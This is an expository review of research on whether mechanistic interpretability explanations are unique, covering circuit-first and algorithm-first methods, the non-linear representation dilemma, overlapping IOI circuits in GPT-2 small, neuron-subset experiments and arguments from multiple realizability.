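In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. They assess the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs for which the circuit alone gives a different output from the whole network. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues interpret a circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, based on a division of its activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The interpretation is consistent if applying the gates to the 0s and 1s of one layer always gives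 the 0s and 1s of the next.

The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. For example, one algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether the inputs are not both 1 (NAND), then combines the two results with AND. For the inputs (1, 0), both checks give 1, so the output is 1. If we replace the NAND result with its value for (1, 1), which is 0, the output becomes 0.

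To test whether a particular neuron carries the NAND result, a researcher makes the same swap in the network. The researcher records the neuron's activation for (1, 1), inserts it while the network processes (1, 0), and checks whether the output also becomes 0. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

### Enumerating every explanation

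Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 with no error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms this way, but both fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in it.

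Another of their XOR networks shows how a single circuit can have many interpretations. One of its neurons has three levels of activation, and the researcher can draw the line between 0 and 1 in two places:

| Inputs | Activation | Line at −0.003 | Line at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | highest | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

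A second neuron in the same layer has the same pattern. Of the circuit's 24 consistent interpretations, 12 treat the first neuron as NAND and the second as NOR, and the other 12 do the reverse, so the criterion does not favour either reading.

For this network, Méloux and colleagues also tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth. Four fitted perfectly, in 12 different locations. These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Two of the four formulas are

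(A or B) and not (A and B)

and

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)),

which differ only in whether a neuron stands for a statement or its negation. But even if we count these as one algorithm, its location is not unique, because either of two neurons can carry the result of "A or B".

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to locate an algorithm. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

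Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result does not show how many circuits a language model would have.

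### When almost any algorithm fits

So far, each intermediate value has corresponded to particular neurons. Researchers often let it correspond to a direction in activation space instead. They convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with an alignment map φ, swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, each new coordinate measures the activations along one direction.

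Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on φ this test becomes trivial. Suppose an algorithm has one intermediate value v:

1. If every input produces different activations, φ can store v in one coordinate and the identity of the input in the others.
2. Swapping v between two inputs may then give a combination of coordinates that no real input produces.
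3. For such a combination, φ⁻¹ can return any unused activations from which the later layers produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

The map φ can therefore make every swap give the right result, whether or not the network uses v. The theorem assumes that the inputs are countable, as texts are, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can lead to every output. The algorithm's steps must also be compatible with the order of the layers, and both the algorithm and the network must solve the task. Under these conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly.

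Sutter and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the name. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

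A flexible nonlinear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, although they could not do the task. A perfect fit therefore does not show that a model uses the algorithm, since the map itself can produce the fit.

Two results limit this conclusion. The learned map no longer worked well when the test sentences contained names absent from training. On another task, an algorithm that copies the first input stayed near 50% IIA with every type of map, and further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for that algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

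Linear maps were more informative. In the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that the network represents information linearly, which is part of what a researcher might want to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Circuits with few connections in common

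In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits that perform the same IOI task in GPT-2 small. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between its attention heads, feedforward layers, input and output. They mainly studied what they call sheaves, which are circuits that can do the task while all other connections carry zeros. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

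In this way, they found two circuits that both chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The circuits also differed in how their connections were spread across the layers.

Repeating the search 20 times produced circuits with only 11 connections in common. Those 11 connections alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them did so 86.7% of the time. This shared core therefore accounts for much of the behaviour, though Chen and colleagues see the small overlap as evidence against a single mechanism.

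Chen and colleagues reply that no single connection in this core is necessary. Removing any one of the three from the full model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, though removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They also found accurate circuits without any of the three when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, but for the combined task no circuit without these connections exceeded 80% accuracy. Whether the core is necessary depends on whether the two orders count as one behaviour or two.

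### Every subset of a group of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined smaller parts of a model. The study started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such an effect requires and whether different neurons could produce it.

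Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models rather than testing Goodfire's neurons. The questions required two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the longer one, and counted the answer as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

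Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons, including the empty one. The table shows how often the full group flipped the answer, and in how many of those cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it.

| Model | Answers flipped by the full group | Flipped by two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
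| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin between the model's scores for the correct answer and the intermediate one. Of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, 13 had separate subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the result is exploratory.

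Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 include two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. Separate subsets can therefore appear or disappear as the margin changes, even if the neurons work in the same way. Finding no separate subsets also doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since neurons outside the chosen 12 might also flip the answer.

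### Seven choices in the analysis

Researchers may also find different circuits because they use different settings. Mahale (2026) studied this problem in *Explanation Multiplicity* because the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Two competent analysts who examine the same model should produce compatible descriptions.

Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven choices:

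- the method for scoring connections;
- the method for removing them;
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations;
- the measure of a circuit's performance;
- the threshold that determines a circuit's size;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed that selects the prompts.

All the options came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their combined connections. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and main layers. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small one mainly in the late layers.

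Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits contained some information.

The circuits also differed in which examples they got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, which is almost exactly the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

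This result differs from that of Chen and colleagues, whose two circuits both solved the task perfectly. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time, so much of the disagreement involves circuits that are poor explanations anyway. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate, so these tended to fail on different examples.

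Mahale also discusses an opposing 2026 result from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the statistics of the inputs for a fixed task and found circuits that looked different but performed the same computation. Both results may be right, because the two studies varied different things. Together they show that overlap alone is a poor test of whether two circuits are competing explanations. Researchers also need to compare what the circuits do on individual examples.

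### Whether stricter criteria restore uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for every part it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit is enough, because a completely different explanation might need only one more neuron.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with a method called Edge Pruning provide a partial test. When the method only had to preserve the choice between the two names, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest overlap rose to 34.0%. The larger size of the second set of circuits explains little of the increase, because random circuits of that size would overlap by less than 1%. Stricter criteria can therefore make circuits more consistent, but here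 they did not make them unique.

Agreeing on a standard procedure has a similar effect. Of Mahale's seven choices, the performance measure had the greatest influence on the statements, and fixing it reduced disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing all seven would leave only one circuit, but this would show only that everyone had followed the same procedure. A criterion supports the claim of a unique mechanism more strongly if there is independent evidence for the criterion, such as evidence that the network represents the relevant information linearly.

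### Whether prediction and control are enough

Another response is that explanations need not be unique if they help people predict and control a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this view with a dispute about alignment maps. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people could still use the resulting explanation to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

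This standard does rule out some bad explanations. The alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues tested fit the original data but failed on unfamiliar names. The neuron groups that Yavuz selected for two-step questions did better, because the subsets with the strongest effects on one wording of a question also tended to have the strongest effects on other wordings.

But researchers can control a model's behaviour through a component without accurately knowing what it represents. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the two answers by 27% and had a similar effect on new questions. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons influenced the answer, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular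 city.

An explanation may also support one prediction but not another. Each of Chen and colleagues' two circuits could do the IOI task alone, but deleting the first circuit's connections from the full model reduced accuracy to 46.2%, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Knowing that a circuit is sufficient is therefore not enough to predict what will happen when it is removed. If usefulness is the standard, researchers have to test each explanation for the use they have in mind.

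### The argument from multiple realizability

A more radical response is to question the aim of finding causal mechanisms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic explanations as causal chains with no unexplained gaps between cause and effect. The objection to seeking them is that one behaviour can have many mechanisms, so tracing one does not explain why the behaviour occurs in general.

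This argument comes from the philosophy of mind. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) describes multiple realizability as the thesis that different physical systems can implement the same mental state. For instance, a human and an alien with a very different brain might both remember an event. Following Jerry Fodor's 1974 work, philosophers often use this thesis to argue that psychology has its own subject matter and does not reduce to neuroscience. By analogy, the right explanation of a network's behaviour might be more abstract than a description of its circuits.

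This is a philosophical argument, and experiments on circuits cannot settle it. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011) holds that Elliott Sober refuted the original version in 1999 and that it rests on contentious assumptions. One reply is that explaining a single case differs from explaining a general pattern. A correct account of how GPT-2 completes a particular sentence remains correct even if another model completes it differently.

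The analogy is also imperfect for circuits, because multiple realizability usually concerns different systems, whereas Chen and colleagues' circuits are parts of the same model. When that model runs normally, with all its connections available, its weights determine one complete computation for each input. Several explanations become possible when researchers leave out most of this computation. The findings therefore show a limit of simplified explanations. Extending that limit to causal explanation in general would require arguing that the complete computation is too complicated to count as an explanation.

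Méloux and colleagues point out that physics also has competing descriptions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same experimental predictions. Researchers have not shown that rival circuits agree this completely. Chen and colleagues' two circuits, for example, both choose the right name on the test prompts, but they might respond differently to other prompts or interventions.
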